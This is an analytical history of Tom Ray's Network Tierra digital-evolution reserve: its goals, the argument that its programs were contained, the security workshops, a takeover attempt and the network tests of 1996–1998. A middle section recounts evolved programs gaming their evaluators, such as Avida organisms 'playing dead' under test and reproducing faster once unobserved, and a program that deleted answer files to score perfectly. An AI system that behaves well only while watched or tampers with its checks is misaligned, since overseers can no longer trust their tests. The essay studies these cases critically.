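This is probably not a rich habitat. An organism would have to deal only with speed, memory, distance and crowding, and a fairly short program might handle all of them. The organisms would also live inside Tierra's virtual machines, where they could sense only what Ray's software passed to them. They could not sense most of what makes the internet complicated for people, such as its text and pictures.

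Ray admitted that evolution in computers might "be too slow to be a practical tool for software generation," but he took encouragement from the speed of computers and of the Cambrian explosion. He thought the explosion might have increased the complexity of living things by eight orders of magnitude in three million years. If complexity had instead built up steadily over the whole history of life, he wrote, the project would probably be hopeless.

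The Cambrian explosion came after some three billion years of microscopic life, and we can't infer from its speed how long the wait must be. Ray acknowledged that unless he could bring his organisms to the threshold of an explosion, it might take millions of years. He also needed such explosions to be something that evolving systems do in general, and biologists, with only one planet to study, could not tell him whether they were. The reserve was partly an experiment to find out, so its success could not be inferred from the biology that inspired it.

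His third argument was a thought experiment. Metal robots with silicon brains, who have never heard of carbon-based life, are holding a meeting. One of them brings a flask of methane, ammonia, hydrogen, water and a few minerals, and asks whether anyone could build a computer from it. The theoreticians suggest some approaches, but the engineers ask why anyone would bother when silicon is so much better. Ray agreed with the engineers, calling carbon chemistry "a lousy medium for information processing". He reasoned that if evolution had still made human minds from it, evolution ought to get further, and sooner, in a medium designed to process information.

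This argument is flawed because a medium can be good for computing but bad for evolving. Ordinary processors handle information very well, yet Ray had to replace their machine language because almost any mutation broke a program written in it. In 1993 he had listed among the field's unsolved problems why some languages evolve readily and others do not. The robots' carbon may have had an advantage that their engineers would not have thought to look for. Ray's argument gives good reasons to try the experiment, particularly since evolution on a single machine had stalled, but much weaker reasons to expect an explosion.

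### A habitat of spare processor time

Tierra would run on each node at low priority, like a screen saver. While the owner was using the computer, Tierra would pause, freezing any organisms there. Ray expected this to favor organisms that left busy machines for idle ones. Since most people sleep at night, a lineage might do well by moving around the planet every day to stay on the dark side. Hayles reports his remark that an observer would see a wave of activity following nightfall around the world.

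A fixed timetable would not always work, because some people work late and others leave long calculations running overnight. An organism that could check conditions before moving would do better than one that simply headed west. The best distance to travel would also vary. Ray noted that if several machines on one local network were idle, offspring might gain more from spreading out among them than from crossing an ocean. Organisms would therefore benefit from some ability to sense conditions, detect patterns in them and coordinate a response, all of which had been useless in the original soup.

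Crowding would complicate matters further. Suppose one idle node is ten times as fast as its neighbors. The first organisms to arrive get plenty of processor time, but once a hundred have gathered there, each gets half as much as it would on a slow node with only five occupants. If every organism follows the rule "go to the fastest machine", they can all end up with less processor time than they would get elsewhere. Ray therefore expected selection for some form of social behavior, perhaps flocking or its opposite. In *Auto-catalytic evolution* he added that a mixture of strategies might solve the problem better than one very clever strategy. The most promising feature of the design is that the value of a strategy would depend on what the other organisms were doing, so the physical network could lead to the interactions between organisms that Ray's theory required.

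Ray also imagined organisms whose cells were spread across the network. Distant cells would report how much processor time was available locally, and a "central nervous system," possibly on a large parallel computer, would determine where the organism went. He and Kurt Thearling had already run a small simulation of the network, but nothing this elaborate had evolved.

According to the *Network Tierra FAQ*, which Ray posted on his website, volunteers would download and install the program themselves and could shut it down whenever they liked. Many home computer owners who connected by modem had asked to join. Ray welcomed them because he thought machines that connected and disconnected would make the environment more interesting.

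### Harvesting wild programs

ATR paid for Ray's work partly because some of the organisms might be marketable, Slack writes, though no one could yet say what they would do. Ray considered this uncertainty an advantage, because the software industry was searching for its next "killer application," a kind of program that everyone would want and nobody had thought of. He compared such programs to rice, silk moths and penicillin mold. People found these in the wild and saw a use for them, rather than inventing them and then breeding them to order.

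Naturalists would first explore the reserve and publish descriptions of its inhabitants, as Ray had done in Costa Rica. Occasionally one of them would notice an organism doing something useful. Programmers would then capture a few specimens, study them in a laboratory and breed them for better performance and less "unruly wild behavior." They might also insert code of their own. In his 1993 paper, Ray compared this to adding a gene to goats so that they produce a valuable protein in their milk. The wild organisms would belong to the public domain, and companies could profit from the versions they domesticated.

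Finally, the programmers would neuter the product so that it could not multiply on a customer's computer, and run it where nothing would cause mutations. Without reproduction or mutation, it could not evolve. Ray also suggested translating it from Tierra's language into ordinary machine code to make it faster. A wild organism was harmless outside Tierra because no real processor could run it. Ray did not discuss the fact that translation would remove this protection, leaving customers to depend on the neutering and whatever testing the company had done.

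Ray favored using evolved programs for loosely defined tasks, such as recognizing patterns, and ruled out accounting and anything else that demands exact calculation. He wrote that the buyer of a guard dog cannot inspect its neural circuits but can tell whether it barks at strangers and is friendly to the family. The comparison is only partly helpful. A buyer can check how a dog behaves in the situations he thinks to try, and people have thousands of years of experience with how dogs behave in others, but they would have had no such experience with a program from the reserve.

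The comparison to crops also has a flaw. Wild plants were useful to people from the start because people eat plants, but network organisms would evolve to find processor time and copy themselves. Ray conceded in 1993 that free evolution of this kind does no useful work for anyone. His prediction about which product would come first was more plausible. Organisms in the reserve would have to find their way around a network, so they might make good "autonomous network agents," programs that move between computers on a user's behalf. Natural selection would then favor roughly the ability that customers wanted. Ray thought software for controlling robots or recognizing voices was much less likely, because the organisms would never encounter the necessary data.

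### The request for a long commitment

Ray asked volunteers to be prepared to take part for a very long time, because nobody knew how long complex software would take to evolve. He thought a few years would be enough to get the system working properly and to see what was possible. If complexity began to increase, the reserve "should become a permanent fixture within the net." He wanted volunteers to try to keep the program running most of the time, but they could stop it for any reason, which would be a local catastrophe for the organisms.

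Ray expected it to be difficult to keep volunteers. People who got nothing in return would probably delete Tierra within days, weeks or months, and he considered such short participation meaningless. He planned to distribute a tool that would let anyone observe any node, but admitted that it would not reveal much to people without the time to study what they saw. Improvements to the software were an even greater threat. Ray's team would not have accounts on most of the machines, so the volunteers would have to install each new version themselves and would "likely tire of the chore." Until the first harvest, the reserve would have to rely on the volunteers' faith in evolution. Slack adds that Ray hoped most of them would be moved by a reverence for life, and urged them to ask what they could do for artificial life as well as what it could do for them.

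Ray's request that the reserve be permanent owes more to conservation than any other part of his plan. He wrote that if today's rain forest reserves become pasture or housing in five thousand years, they will have failed, because the survival of species is a matter of thousands or millions of years. This reasoning does not transfer easily to computers, because a program, unlike a species that has lost its forest, can be copied onto a disk and started again later. A better reason to keep a successful reserve running was that its organisms would go on evolving, which would give people more to study and harvest. That reason would hold only as long as people thought the benefit was worth the processor time.

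### The rain forest reserve

In *A Proposal to Create Two Biodiversity Reserves*, a page on his website from August 1995, Ray presented the digital reserve together with a plan to protect rain forest in the Sarapiquí region of northern Costa Rica, where he had worked for years. The two reserves would secure the future of existing forms of life and make space for new ones.

The Costa Rican plan was far more concrete. According to *The Plan*, the first step was to buy Finca La Martita, a 670-hectare farm, for an estimated $330,000. The farm's neighbors feared that the owner was about to log it. Later steps would connect the surrounding hills and wetlands to a national park. In *Sardinal and Arrepentidos Hills*, Ray (1995) noted that this land was too rugged or too wet for farms and houses. In *Chilamate* (1995), Ray lists himself as the owner of one of three small private reserves in the area,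 which were separated by strips of cow pasture a hundred meters wide.

As with the digital reserve, Ray worried most about how long the rain forest reserve would last. In *A Proposal to Consolidate and Stabilize the Rain Forest Reserves*, Ray (1995) argued that the land would eventually go to other uses unless the people living around it wanted the forest to remain, and that letting them earn money from it was a powerful way to make them want this. He therefore proposed a nature tourism business run by the community. The Nature Conservancy, an American conservation organization, would handle the donations, and the Costa Rican government had said it was willing to expropriate land if necessary. The digital reserve had no equivalent of expropriation, and anyone who lost interest could remove it from their computer. In 2021, Grow by Ginkgo reported that Ray was still maintaining 50 acres of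 Costa Rican rain forest.

Ray told Slack that both reserves would let organisms evolve and behave freely "with a minimum of human intervention." Leaving organisms alone in a rain forest protects existing species that nobody could bring back. The digital reserve would start with nothing to protect, and a duty to preserve living species does not imply a duty to create new ones. The comparison would be stronger once something remarkable had evolved there, since a second run might never produce it. Even then, saving a copy would largely meet the obligation.

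Ray's plans also suggest that he did not think individual organisms had a right to be left alone. Volunteers could switch them off at any time, and anyone could capture, alter and neuter them. His main reason for not interfering was practical. He believed that trying to steer evolution during an explosion of diversity would probably hold it back. This reason for leaving the population alone applies only while the experiment is running.

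Hayles questioned whether the reserve would contain wildlife. She was struck by Ray's claim that the form and process of life in a computer are natural and only the medium is artificial. In her view, words such as "parasite" and "mother cell" express what Ray designed Tierra to produce, and they lead people to see running code as the purposeful behavior of an animal. She pointed out that Tierra actually displayed a bar chart of program lengths. Evolution in Tierra may still have been real, since the programs did reproduce, vary and undergo selection, but her criticism shows that calling the project a biodiversity reserve cannot settle what we owe to the programs in it. Granting that they are alive would not help much either, since bacteria also live and evolve, and hospitals kill them without regret when sterilizing instruments.

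Ray clearly put organic life before artificial life. In his 1993 paper, he rejected some colleagues' hope that artificial life would one day replace organic life, and wrote that he wanted to die in his patch of Costa Rican forest and leave it to his daughter. He also warned that freely evolving artificial organisms were potentially dangerous to organic life, and that people should confine them at least until they understood what such organisms could do. The forest needed protection from people, but the digital reserve also required protecting people from the organisms. Ray proposed to do this with the same virtual machine that had contained them on a single computer.

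## The case for containment and the attempts to test it, 1995–1996

Organisms in the original Tierra had no instructions for sending messages. Network Tierra, the version that links many computers, needed such instructions so that organisms could move from node to node. Ray therefore needed to show that an organism could cross the internet without being able to affect machines outside the reserve. He set out his argument in the 1995 proposal, and programmers and advisers discussed its weak points at two workshops in 1995 and 1996.

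### How an organism would travel

Ray began with the argument he had used for the original Tierra, that an organism was only data on a real machine. He thought an organism was no more likely to run there than a Macintosh program was to run on an IBM PC, or than spreadsheet figures were to start copying themselves.

On the network, an ordinary program emulated each virtual machine and carried messages to and from the others. Unlike the organisms, this program did not evolve. *Tierra Network Version* (Charrel, 1995) describes how it moved organisms between machines. Agnès Charrel, a French telecommunications student, helped write the software at ATR between August 1994 and January 1995. When an organism left for another node, the Tierra program copied its code into a message, added a number at the front to show that the message contained a genome, and sent it. The Tierra program on the other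 machine read the number and copied the code into its own soup, where the organism began to receive processor time.

Ray exaggerated when he concluded that the organisms would not be able to sense the real machines or the real network at all. They could not act on the real machines, but they could learn about possible destinations through TPing, a message used to find out how fast and how crowded another node is. By the time Charrel left, the reply also included the other machine's operating system, its local time and the time a message took to reach it.

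Mutants might also try to move to machines outside the experiment. An internet address was then a 32-bit number, and a faulty organism could easily produce one that belonged to a bank. The *Network Tierra FAQ* explains that Tierra would never use such a number directly. Each node kept a list of participating machines and replaced any requested address with the listed one that differed from it in the fewest bits. For example, if addresses had only four bits and the list contained 1001 and 0100, an organism that requested 1011 would go to 1001, because 1011 differs from 1001 in one bit and from 0100 in all four.

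This safeguard depends on the accuracy of the list. In Charrel's design, a node that received a Tierra message from an unknown machine automatically added the sender to its list. This let the reserve grow without anyone keeping a register of members, but it also let anyone who could imitate a Tierra message join. A false announcement might even have listed a machine that was not running Tierra. That machine would have received some useless traffic, but it would not have been infected, since nothing on it could run the organisms.

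The Tierra program did not copy itself or move between machines, so it ran only where volunteers had installed it. Spafford's objection about consent therefore did not apply. Ray compared the reserve to the World Wide Web, which exists because many people choose to run web servers. A visitor to a web server can read only the files it offers. Similarly, the organisms would have access to one block of memory, but not to the disk or the rest of the computer's memory.

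Ray did not know how much traffic the organisms would generate. He planned to cap each organism's communication so that mutants could not flood the network, and to monitor total traffic. If traffic was still too high, he would charge organisms for network access, which should favor those that used it sparingly. Charrel's software also stored the answers to TPing requests, so that when a second organism asked about the same node, its own machine could answer without sending anything.

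However, a limit on each organism does not limit the total, because the number of organisms can grow. Their traffic also uses up network capacity, whether or not any machine can execute its contents. Morris's worm did its harm mainly by using up resources, and organisms that never left their virtual machines could do the same to a slow connection. The network tests of 1996–1998 showed that this was a practical problem.

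### The first workshop

Sun Microsystems hired Tsutomu Shimomura of the San Diego Supercomputer Center to review the project's security. He had become famous for tracking down the hacker Kevin Mitnick. In 1995 he attended the first Tierra workshop, which the Santa Fe Institute largely paid for. In *Who*, Ray lists eleven participants, most of whom were adapting Tierra to different kinds of computer or working on Avida.

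Shimomura, who knew Tierra only in outline, began with general advice. The designers of a secure system should first decide what to allow and what to prevent, then ask what they think their design and code do, and finally ask what the system really does. They need tests to answer the last question, because it can be very hard to prove that a program behaves as its programmers believe.

*A network experiment* (Ray, 1995) reports that institutions in Switzerland, Belgium, Britain, the United States and Japan offered Ray 130 computers, and that he used some of them to set up a network on which Shimomura could experiment. Shimomura chose not to do so during the workshop, so the participants discussed how they thought the system behaved without any test results from him.

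Shimomura saw two risks peculiar to Tierra. The first was that outsiders might steal its computing power. A large Network Tierra would be a general-purpose computer, perhaps the largest in the world. A hacker could design an organism that reproduced better than the wild ones and carried out a calculation for him, and evolution might even improve its performance. The participants compared this to cutting down the rain forest to plant bananas, or to plant cocaine if the calculation was one that volunteers would object to, such as breaking codes.

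Ray replied that domesticated organisms do not survive in the wild, and that bananas planted in a rain forest die. An organism that carried someone else's calculation would have more to copy and execute than its rivals, so natural selection would either eliminate it or remove the calculation from its code. Even a small burden would matter. If the hacker's organisms left 20 offspring for every 21 that the wild ones left, the ratio of the hacker's organisms to wild ones would fall to less than 1 percent of its starting value after 100 generations.

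Some participants were not convinced. They thought a talented programmer might design an organism that competed well and kept its function long enough to do its job, and that people would try because it would be fun. This objection is reasonable, since a hacker's organism does not need to survive forever. Ray also assumes that the wild organisms are already efficient. An expertly written organism might outcompete poorly adapted ones despite its burden.

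Ray then suggested a way around natural selection. A hacker could set up false nodes and flood the reserve with organisms from them, replacing the organisms as fast as selection removed them. Everyone agreed that this could work, although it would be difficult and the hacker might still not get his calculation done. The participants proposed tools for detecting a flood, but thought a single planted organism would be much harder to notice, perhaps impossible, unless its owner gave himself away by collecting results from across the network.

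Shimomura's second concern was privacy. Tierra ran on whatever processor time the user left over, so a node's speed reflected what the user was doing. Anyone who collected TPing data could work out when people were at their machines. Ray wanted the organisms to respond to these daily habits, so hiding this information from them would have spoiled the experiment. The participants decided that Tierra's documentation should explain both risks and let volunteers judge for themselves. This is fair to the person who installs the program, but less so to a colleague who uses the same computer and has never read the documentation.

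The public was more worried that the organisms would escape and run wild on the internet. The participants agreed unanimously that this "Terminator 2 / Jurassic Park scenario" was not a security issue, because the organisms were securely confined within a network of virtual machines. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most of them were working on the project or a similar one, and the only independent security expert had not yet tested the system. They were also describing the system's design, and Shimomura had just warned them that a working program may differ from its design.

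### An attempt to take over the reserve

Manor Askenazi, a researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, took up Shimomura's idea as a challenge and tried to "industrialize" the reserve by replacing its wild organisms with useful programs. His work was a topic of the second workshop, in 1996. Ray (1996) reports in *Manor Askenazi's efforts to subvert Tierra* that Askenazi wanted to win with well-designed organisms and was not interested in flooding the reserve from a false node, which he considered less elegant.

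Askenazi wrote very fast replicators to outcompete the wild organisms and then kill themselves, leaving empty soups for slower organisms that carried the useful programs. The plan failed because the replicators stopped killing themselves before they had finished clearing the soups. Any mutant whose suicide code no longer worked kept reproducing after its relatives had died, and its descendants took over.

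This result supports Ray's general point that natural selection removes behavior that does not help an organism reproduce. It does not directly confirm his prediction about domesticated organisms, because Askenazi's plan failed before they could take over empty soups. Askenazi's decision to empty the soups first suggests that he, too, expected domesticated organisms to lose in direct competition. His failure also does not show that the reserve was safe from a takeover, because he had ruled out the one method that everyone at the first workshop thought would work.

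The experiment also implies that natural selection will tend to remove a safeguard that is part of an organism's own code and reduces its reproduction, as it removed Askenazi's suicide code. A self-destruct routine written into the ancestor would therefore have been almost useless in the long run. Ray had put his safeguards in the Tierra program, which did not mutate.

### E-mail and copied versions of Tierra

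Ray defended the carrier software by comparing it to e-mail. People are uncontrollable and sometimes malicious, he wrote, yet their messages "do not cause problems on the net because they are just data." Wild organisms would likewise produce the messages passed between Tierra installations, he argued, but the program carrying them would be as well behaved as a mail program.

The claim about e-mail was already wrong in 1995. Morris's worm had entered some computers in 1988 through Sendmail, a widely used mail program with a debugging feature that let a sender run commands on the receiving machine. Worse examples followed. In March 1999 the Melissa virus spread as a Microsoft Word document attached to an e-mail. When the recipient opened it, instructions in the document sent copies to the first fifty entries in the recipient's address book. The ILOVEYOU worm of May 2000 did much the same with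 an attached script and also overwrote files. BubbleBoy, which appeared in late 1999, exploited a flaw in Microsoft's software and needed no attachment. In some mail programs, previewing the message was enough to trigger it.

These cases show two ways data can become dangerous. The program that receives it may have a flaw, as Sendmail did, or may be designed to treat it as instructions, as Word was. Tierra is closer to Word, because its purpose is to execute the code that arrives. However, instructions in a Word document could read an address book and send mail, whereas Tierra's could only work within the soup and send messages to other Tierra nodes. The comparison with e-mail therefore does not show that Tierra was safe, but the limits of its language are still a good argument for its safety, provided that the program enforces them. The e-mail worms were also written to exploit particular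 software, whereas evolution has no chosen target.

Ray's argument also depends on what other people do with Tierra, because anyone can write a program that executes its organisms. Ray (1996), in *Simon Fraser's independent MacTierra*, describes a Macintosh version that Fraser wrote using only the published account of the original. It was easier to use than Ray's software, and Fraser and Askenazi demonstrated it at the second workshop by running Askenazi's takeover experiments. MacTierra's *How it works* assures users that organisms "escaping" to infect the computer "cannot happen" in either version.

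That is probably true of both, since Fraser's language had the same limited set of instructions as the original. But the assurance covers only those two programs. Another programmer could add an instruction that deletes files, or leave out the conversion of addresses. He could even write a worm that carried a small copy of Tierra, so that organisms could evolve on machines whose owners had never installed it. The organisms could not do any of this themselves, but no safeguard within Network Tierra could stop a person from doing it. Ray's argument concerns only the organisms' abilities, so it does not rule out misuse by people.

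### The crashes of May 1996

The rest of the containment argument depends on the Tierra program working as its developers intended. They knew it had faults. Charrel warned that a single typing mistake in the file of addresses would crash it. She also admitted that the code was much messier than her description suggested, because three people had been working on it and many variables were probably obsolete or inconsistent.

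Ray wrote the code for the instructions himself, although he said he was probably the least qualified person for the job. In *Tom Ray's Presentation of the Status of the Instruction Sets* (1996), he says he found a number of bugs when he reviewed this code for the second workshop. He expected more to appear, because nobody had yet used many of the new instructions.

In mid-May 1996, the first ancestor written for the network ran for five days on four nodes with mutation switched off. On May 27, Ray's team started another four-node test with mutation on, and the system quickly crashed. The ancestor had used only some of the available instructions. Mutation changed these into others that had never run before, and several of those were faulty. The team took about two weeks to repair them.

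The crashes were "segmentation violations", which occur when an operating system stops a program that tries to use memory it is not allowed to access. They show that the carrier software had bugs its developers had missed, and that evolving organisms could trigger them. Random changes to the organisms were enough to reach untested code, whether or not the organisms benefited.

No organism left its virtual machine in these crashes, and the operating system provided a second barrier by stopping the faulty program. But this barrier protects only memory that does not belong to Tierra, so it might not have stopped a bad instruction from writing to the wrong place in Tierra's own memory. The FAQ's statement that organisms could not reach any other memory described the design correctly, but the program did not yet fully enforce that limit. Ray still wrote, in a description of Tierra he posted that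 July, that the virtual system provided "absolute security."

Escape would have required much more than a crash. First, a fault would have had to put some of an organism's bytes where the real processor would read its next instruction. Human attackers do this on purpose by sending a program more data than it has reserved space for, as Morris's worm did in 1988. Tierra was written in C, which does not prevent this. The bytes would then have had to make sense as instructions for that processor, which was unlikely because organisms in the version that Charrel describes used only 32 of the 256 possible byte values. Finally, the escaped code would have had to find another computer, get into it without Tierra's help and copy itself there.

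Natural selection could hardly have built up the ability to escape in stages. An organism that corrupted the Tierra program would usually have crashed it and died along with every other organism on the node, so partial progress would have brought no advantage. Even an organism that escaped would have consisted of the brittle machine code that Ray had avoided, so it would probably not have evolved much further. The participants at the first workshop were right to consider escape very unlikely, but these obstacles are a better reason for that conclusion than the perfect confinement they assumed.

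### What evolving programs do with faults

Natural selection is much more likely to find faults that help organisms succeed inside a system than faults that let them escape it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), in which Joel Lehman and colleagues collected 32 anecdotes from researchers in the field, includes many examples. When Karl Sims evolved simulated swimming creatures in the 1990s, some of them twitched small body parts very quickly. This exploited rounding-like errors in the simulation of motion and drove them through the water at impossible speeds. The fault raised their scores within the simulation but did not take them outside it.

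Evolution can even reward programs for crashing their competitors. In 1997 students in a class at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One program, which had evolved, won many games by making a move extremely far away. Its opponents enlarged their record of the board to include the move, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited. A comparable mutant in Network Tierra might have sent messages that disabled competitors' nodes while its own kept running. It would have been a nuisance to volunteers even without escaping.

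Another anecdote shows why it matters what a language allows programs to do. Researchers were evolving repairs for faulty computer programs and scored each candidate by comparing its output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, which left the scoring software with nothing to compare, so it gave every candidate a perfect score. These were ordinary programs that, unlike Tierra's organisms, could access the disk. The anecdote therefore supports Ray's choice of a virtual machine, but it also gives good reason to worry about evolving programs outside one.

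The best-known case in the collection involves Charles Ofria, an Avida researcher who had attended the first Tierra workshop. In a later experiment, he wanted to study how organisms adapt to high mutation rates without letting them evolve to reproduce faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused and measured how fast the mutant reproduced in a separate test environment. If the mutant reproduced faster than its parent, the system deleted it.

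Reproduction rates stayed constant at first and then began to rise, which should have been impossible. Ofria discovered that the test environment always gave organisms the same inputs. Some organisms had evolved to stop reproducing when they received those inputs, so they appeared harmless in the test but reproduced quickly in the main population. Ofria called this "playing dead." The test itself had selected for this behavior, because mutants that happened to stop reproducing during the test survived and the others were deleted.

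Ofria next gave the test environment the same random inputs as the main one, but this only partly solved the problem because some organisms now only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their reproduction. One that performed a task half the time had an even chance of appearing slow during the test, and afterward it could reproduce faster. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking reproduction rates along each line of descent in the main population and deleting any organism that outpaced its ancestors.

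These organisms also stayed in Ofria's system, where he could examine them, and he eventually got the result he wanted. But the test meant to predict how an organism would behave elsewhere had failed. Ray's plan to sell domesticated organisms relied on tests of this kind. If breeders put every generation through the same test, they might get organisms that behaved well only while being tested.

Ofria's solution would also have been hard to apply to the reserve. He controlled the system that held all his organisms and could delete any organism while it was running. Ray's team would have had to build such monitoring into Tierra before distributing it, or persuade thousands of volunteers to install a new version.

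## The network tests of 1996–1998

After repairing the faults that had crashed Tierra in May 1996, Ray's team at ATR could test his idea on real networks. They aimed for something much smaller than a Cambrian explosion. They seeded the network with an ancestor that had two cell types, which are groups of parallel processes that run different parts of its code, and observed how it evolved by natural selection. Ray (1998), in *Discussion*, names two milestones for the project. Both cell types had to survive, and then the number of cell types had to increase. Ray was not trying to find out how the first division of labor arises, so the ancestor already had one, just as the original Tierra had started with a program that could already copy itself.

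### The networked ancestor

The team wrote the first version of the ancestor in April and May 1996 and revised it over the following year. *The Network Ancestor* (Ray 1998) describes the final form, which occupied 960 bytes of memory, including 320 for the code it passed to its offspring and 512 for data. It began as a single process that measured the length of its code, as the original ancestor had done, and then split in two. One process jumped to the code for reproduction and the other to the code for sensing. The reproductive process split again, so that two cells could each copy half of the genome. Meanwhile, the sensory process doubled three times and became eight cells.

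Each sensory cell read a record about one node. The records came from TPing messages and gave the node's speed, in virtual instructions per second, and the number of organisms living there. The ancestor did not use other entries, such as the size of the soup and how much of the time the node had been connected to the network.

The ancestor compared the eight records in a three-round knockout tournament. It divided each node's speed by its number of organisms, and in each pair the record with the higher result replaced the other. With all the cells working at once, each tournament took about 510 steps and copying the genome took about 1,030, so the ancestor could hold two tournaments before each birth. In the second, it compared the winner of the first with seven new records, which made fifteen nodes in all. It then sent its offspring to the best of the fifteen, and Tierra erased the local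 copy.

Dividing a node's speed by its number of organisms estimates how much processor time each organism gets. In a log from July 3, 1996, one node was executing 9,900 instructions a second for 237 organisms at 10:51 a.m., or about 42 each. Eighteen minutes later, after Tierra had killed the node's population by design, the node held only two organisms and was executing 935 instructions a second, or about 468 each. An organism choosing by speed alone would have preferred the node as it was at 10:51, even though a newcomer would have received only about 42 instructions a second then, compared with about 312 eighteen minutes later.

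The estimate was rough. Tierra gave an organism processor time for each of its cells, so organisms with many cells got more than an equal share. The speed was also an average over the last million instructions, which took about eighteen minutes on a node running at 935 instructions a second, and conditions could change a good deal in that time.

### Lost migrants and the apocalypse

In June 1996 the team ran the ancestor on a local network with mutation switched on. More than 90 percent of the organisms that set out for another node never arrived. Natural selection therefore strongly favored staying put, and the organisms quickly evolved to reproduce only on their own node.

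Much of the problem came from how Tierra handled messages. It sent them by UDP, a fast internet protocol that does not confirm delivery, and accepted only one incoming message between organisms' turns at the processor. These turns could now be forty times as long as in the original Tierra, because the organisms were longer and had several cells. Messages piled up during the turns until there was no room for more.

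The organisms made this worse by sending too many TPing requests. The first version of the ancestor halved the age of each record several times, accepted the record if the result was zero, and otherwise requested newer data. When mutation damaged the halving steps, the organism required fresher and fresher records. TPing traffic grew by a factor of a hundred to a thousand early in each run, then fell as the organisms stopped migrating. A request used only one of the sender's processor cycles, but the congestion affected everyone. The team raised this to ten cycles and made it a fatal error to send a request while an earlier reply was still waiting.

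Another problem was that the ancestor could cross a local network but could not get from Japan to the United States. It was 2,616 bytes long when packed for transmission, and some routes could not carry a UDP message of more than about 1,500 bytes. Joseph Hart, a programmer on the project, had largely solved these problems by October. His version split large genomes across several messages, used one byte for each instruction instead of four, and stored incoming messages as soon as they arrived.

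Migration would not have been worthwhile even with better delivery. A small, fast organism that ignored the network could fill a soup just as it had on a single computer. At the second Tierra workshop, Askenazi suggested an occasional catastrophe that would kill every organism on one node. Immigrants could then repopulate the empty soup, but a lineage that had never left the node would be gone. The team wrote a routine to do this on June 14 and called it the apocalypse. Ray described it as "an absolute selection against non-migratory organisms."

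His 1995 proposal had relied on owners to cause such disturbances by switching off their machines. The apocalypse made the disturbances certain, so only lineages that migrated lasted. But they did not have to migrate intelligently, because an organism that sent its offspring to random nodes could survive an apocalypse as well as one that compared nodes carefully.

At first, Tierra did not work properly after an apocalypse, and the team took a week to fix it. Ray then ran a network of four nodes from June 21 to June 27, with an apocalypse every million instructions on one node and every twenty million on the others. Organisms of the ancestor's length, which was then 640 bytes, dominated all four nodes throughout, for between 2,579 and 5,159 generations. Ray suspected that the new machine language was poorly suited to evolution. In July he tried settings that favored small organisms, and the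 usual length fell first to 512 bytes and later to 256. One of the successful 256-byte organisms had its instructions in a very different order from the ancestor's, so Ray decided that he had underestimated the language.

He also gave Tierra new ways to alter genomes, such as inserting a section of one organism's code into another's offspring. He had no theory for predicting which changes would help, and admitted he was relying on "intuition not science."

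After one apocalypse, recorded in the log of July 3, immigrants kept arriving but died out before they could establish themselves, and the soup took about an hour to refill. On other occasions it recovered almost at once. Ray worried that, with only four nodes on the network, several apocalypses close together might kill the entire population.

Migration also produced nodes where no organisms were born, because the residents sent all their offspring elsewhere. Without newborns to replace them, the residents accumulated mutations until they no longer worked. They still counted as occupants, so a node with no working organisms looked crowded to organisms elsewhere. The team changed Tierra to kill any organism that had gone too long without reproducing.

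### The loss of the sensory cells

The first test with the whole system working took place in November 1996 and lasted about four days. The ancestor had two copying cells and one sensory cell. An organism sampled halfway through had stopped comparing nodes and sent its offspring to whichever address came next on the list. It still had two cell types, but it now had eight copying cells. An organism from the end of the test had sixteen copying cells and no sensory cell.

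Ray counted the result as negative, although the test had been biased against keeping the sensory cell. The team had limited each organism to sixteen cells, and copying cells normally came in powers of two, so keeping even one sensory cell limited an organism to eight copying cells instead of sixteen. The team also found faults that had made the TPing data unreliable, which meant that organisms with a sensory cell had been giving up eight copying cells for poor information.

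Before the December test, the team repaired several of these faults and took over updating the TPing records by having each node send a request to every other node after every million instructions it executed. Ray (1997) reports in *Results* that about 140 machines took part. They were at ATR and Aizu University in Japan, the University of Delaware and the Santa Fe Institute in the United States, the Free University of Brussels, Sussex University in England, and the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne.

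Over 48 hours, a node at ATR collected 504,589 readings of the other nodes' speeds. Of these, 188,594, or 37 percent, were zero. A zero usually meant that someone was using the machine and Tierra had gone to sleep. Any organism that moved to a sleeping node died, so Ray expected strong selection for avoiding such nodes.

His expectation was reasonable. If the readings were typical, an organism that sent its offspring to random nodes would have lost about 37 of every 100. One that always avoided sleeping nodes would have had about 1.6 times as many surviving offspring, even before any benefit from choosing faster machines. But an organism might gain about as much by doubling its copying cells, which would nearly halve its copying time, so the sensory cells were worth keeping only if they guided offspring well.

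They disappeared again. Early organisms in the December run went through the list of nodes in order, and later ones chose their destinations with a random number generator. Ray thought the ancestor might be looking at too few nodes, so in January 1997 he gave it eight sensory cells instead of one, but the result was the same. He suggested that many machines changed speed too erratically for the ancestor to predict, in which case moving at random was probably the best strategy.

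In *Non-functional Sensory System*, Ray (1998) describes a typical organism that had lost its sensory cells. Its genome was 4,352 bytes long, more than thirteen times the length of the ancestor's, but it executed only 125 of those bytes. Its reproductive process doubled eight times to produce 256 cells, the limit in that run, and each cell copied seventeen bytes. They finished after 202 steps, compared with 1,030 for the ancestor.

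The 256 processes then went on to execute whatever code came next, and the organism became disordered. One process happened to reach the instruction that released the daughter on the local node. Two steps later, another moved the mother to a random machine, where it had to develop again. Ray called this "programmed senescence." The organism was much longer than its ancestor but simpler, because all its cells did the same job. Natural selection on the network had favored fast copying, much as it had on a single computer.

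### Complaints and congestion

During the November test, two users wrote to ask Ray's team to remove Tierra from their machines. Tierra ran at the lowest priority, and the team had noticed no slowdown on its own computers. Ray suspected that the users had become alarmed after seeing a meter that showed their processors were always busy.

The team responded by trying to make Tierra "more stealthy, in order to avoid annoying users." Instead of keeping a remote session open to every machine, they now started Tierra in the background and logged off. This also solved the problem of sessions repeatedly breaking at three of the sites. They made Tierra sleep for ten or twenty minutes (Ray gives both figures) after every touch of the keyboard or mouse.

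Having the program sleep while people were working was a real concession, since it gave them back the whole processor. Making it less noticeable conceded nothing to users who did not want it on their computers, because they had just as much reason to object to a program they could not easily see.

These complaints also show that the tests did not follow the rule that someone had to install Tierra on a machine before it could take part. Ray still repeated this rule in 1998, but his team started the program remotely on machines that institutions had made available. For example, Ray reports that a researcher in Lausanne offered twenty workstations for the 1995 experiment. The people who worked at such machines may never have been asked, so Spafford's objection about consent applied to some extent.

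Tests on the international network continued almost without a break from January 1997. On February 14, the team received a complaint that Tierra was causing packet storms, which are bursts of messages that clog a network. They stopped using machines outside ATR and went back to their own networks to look for the cause.

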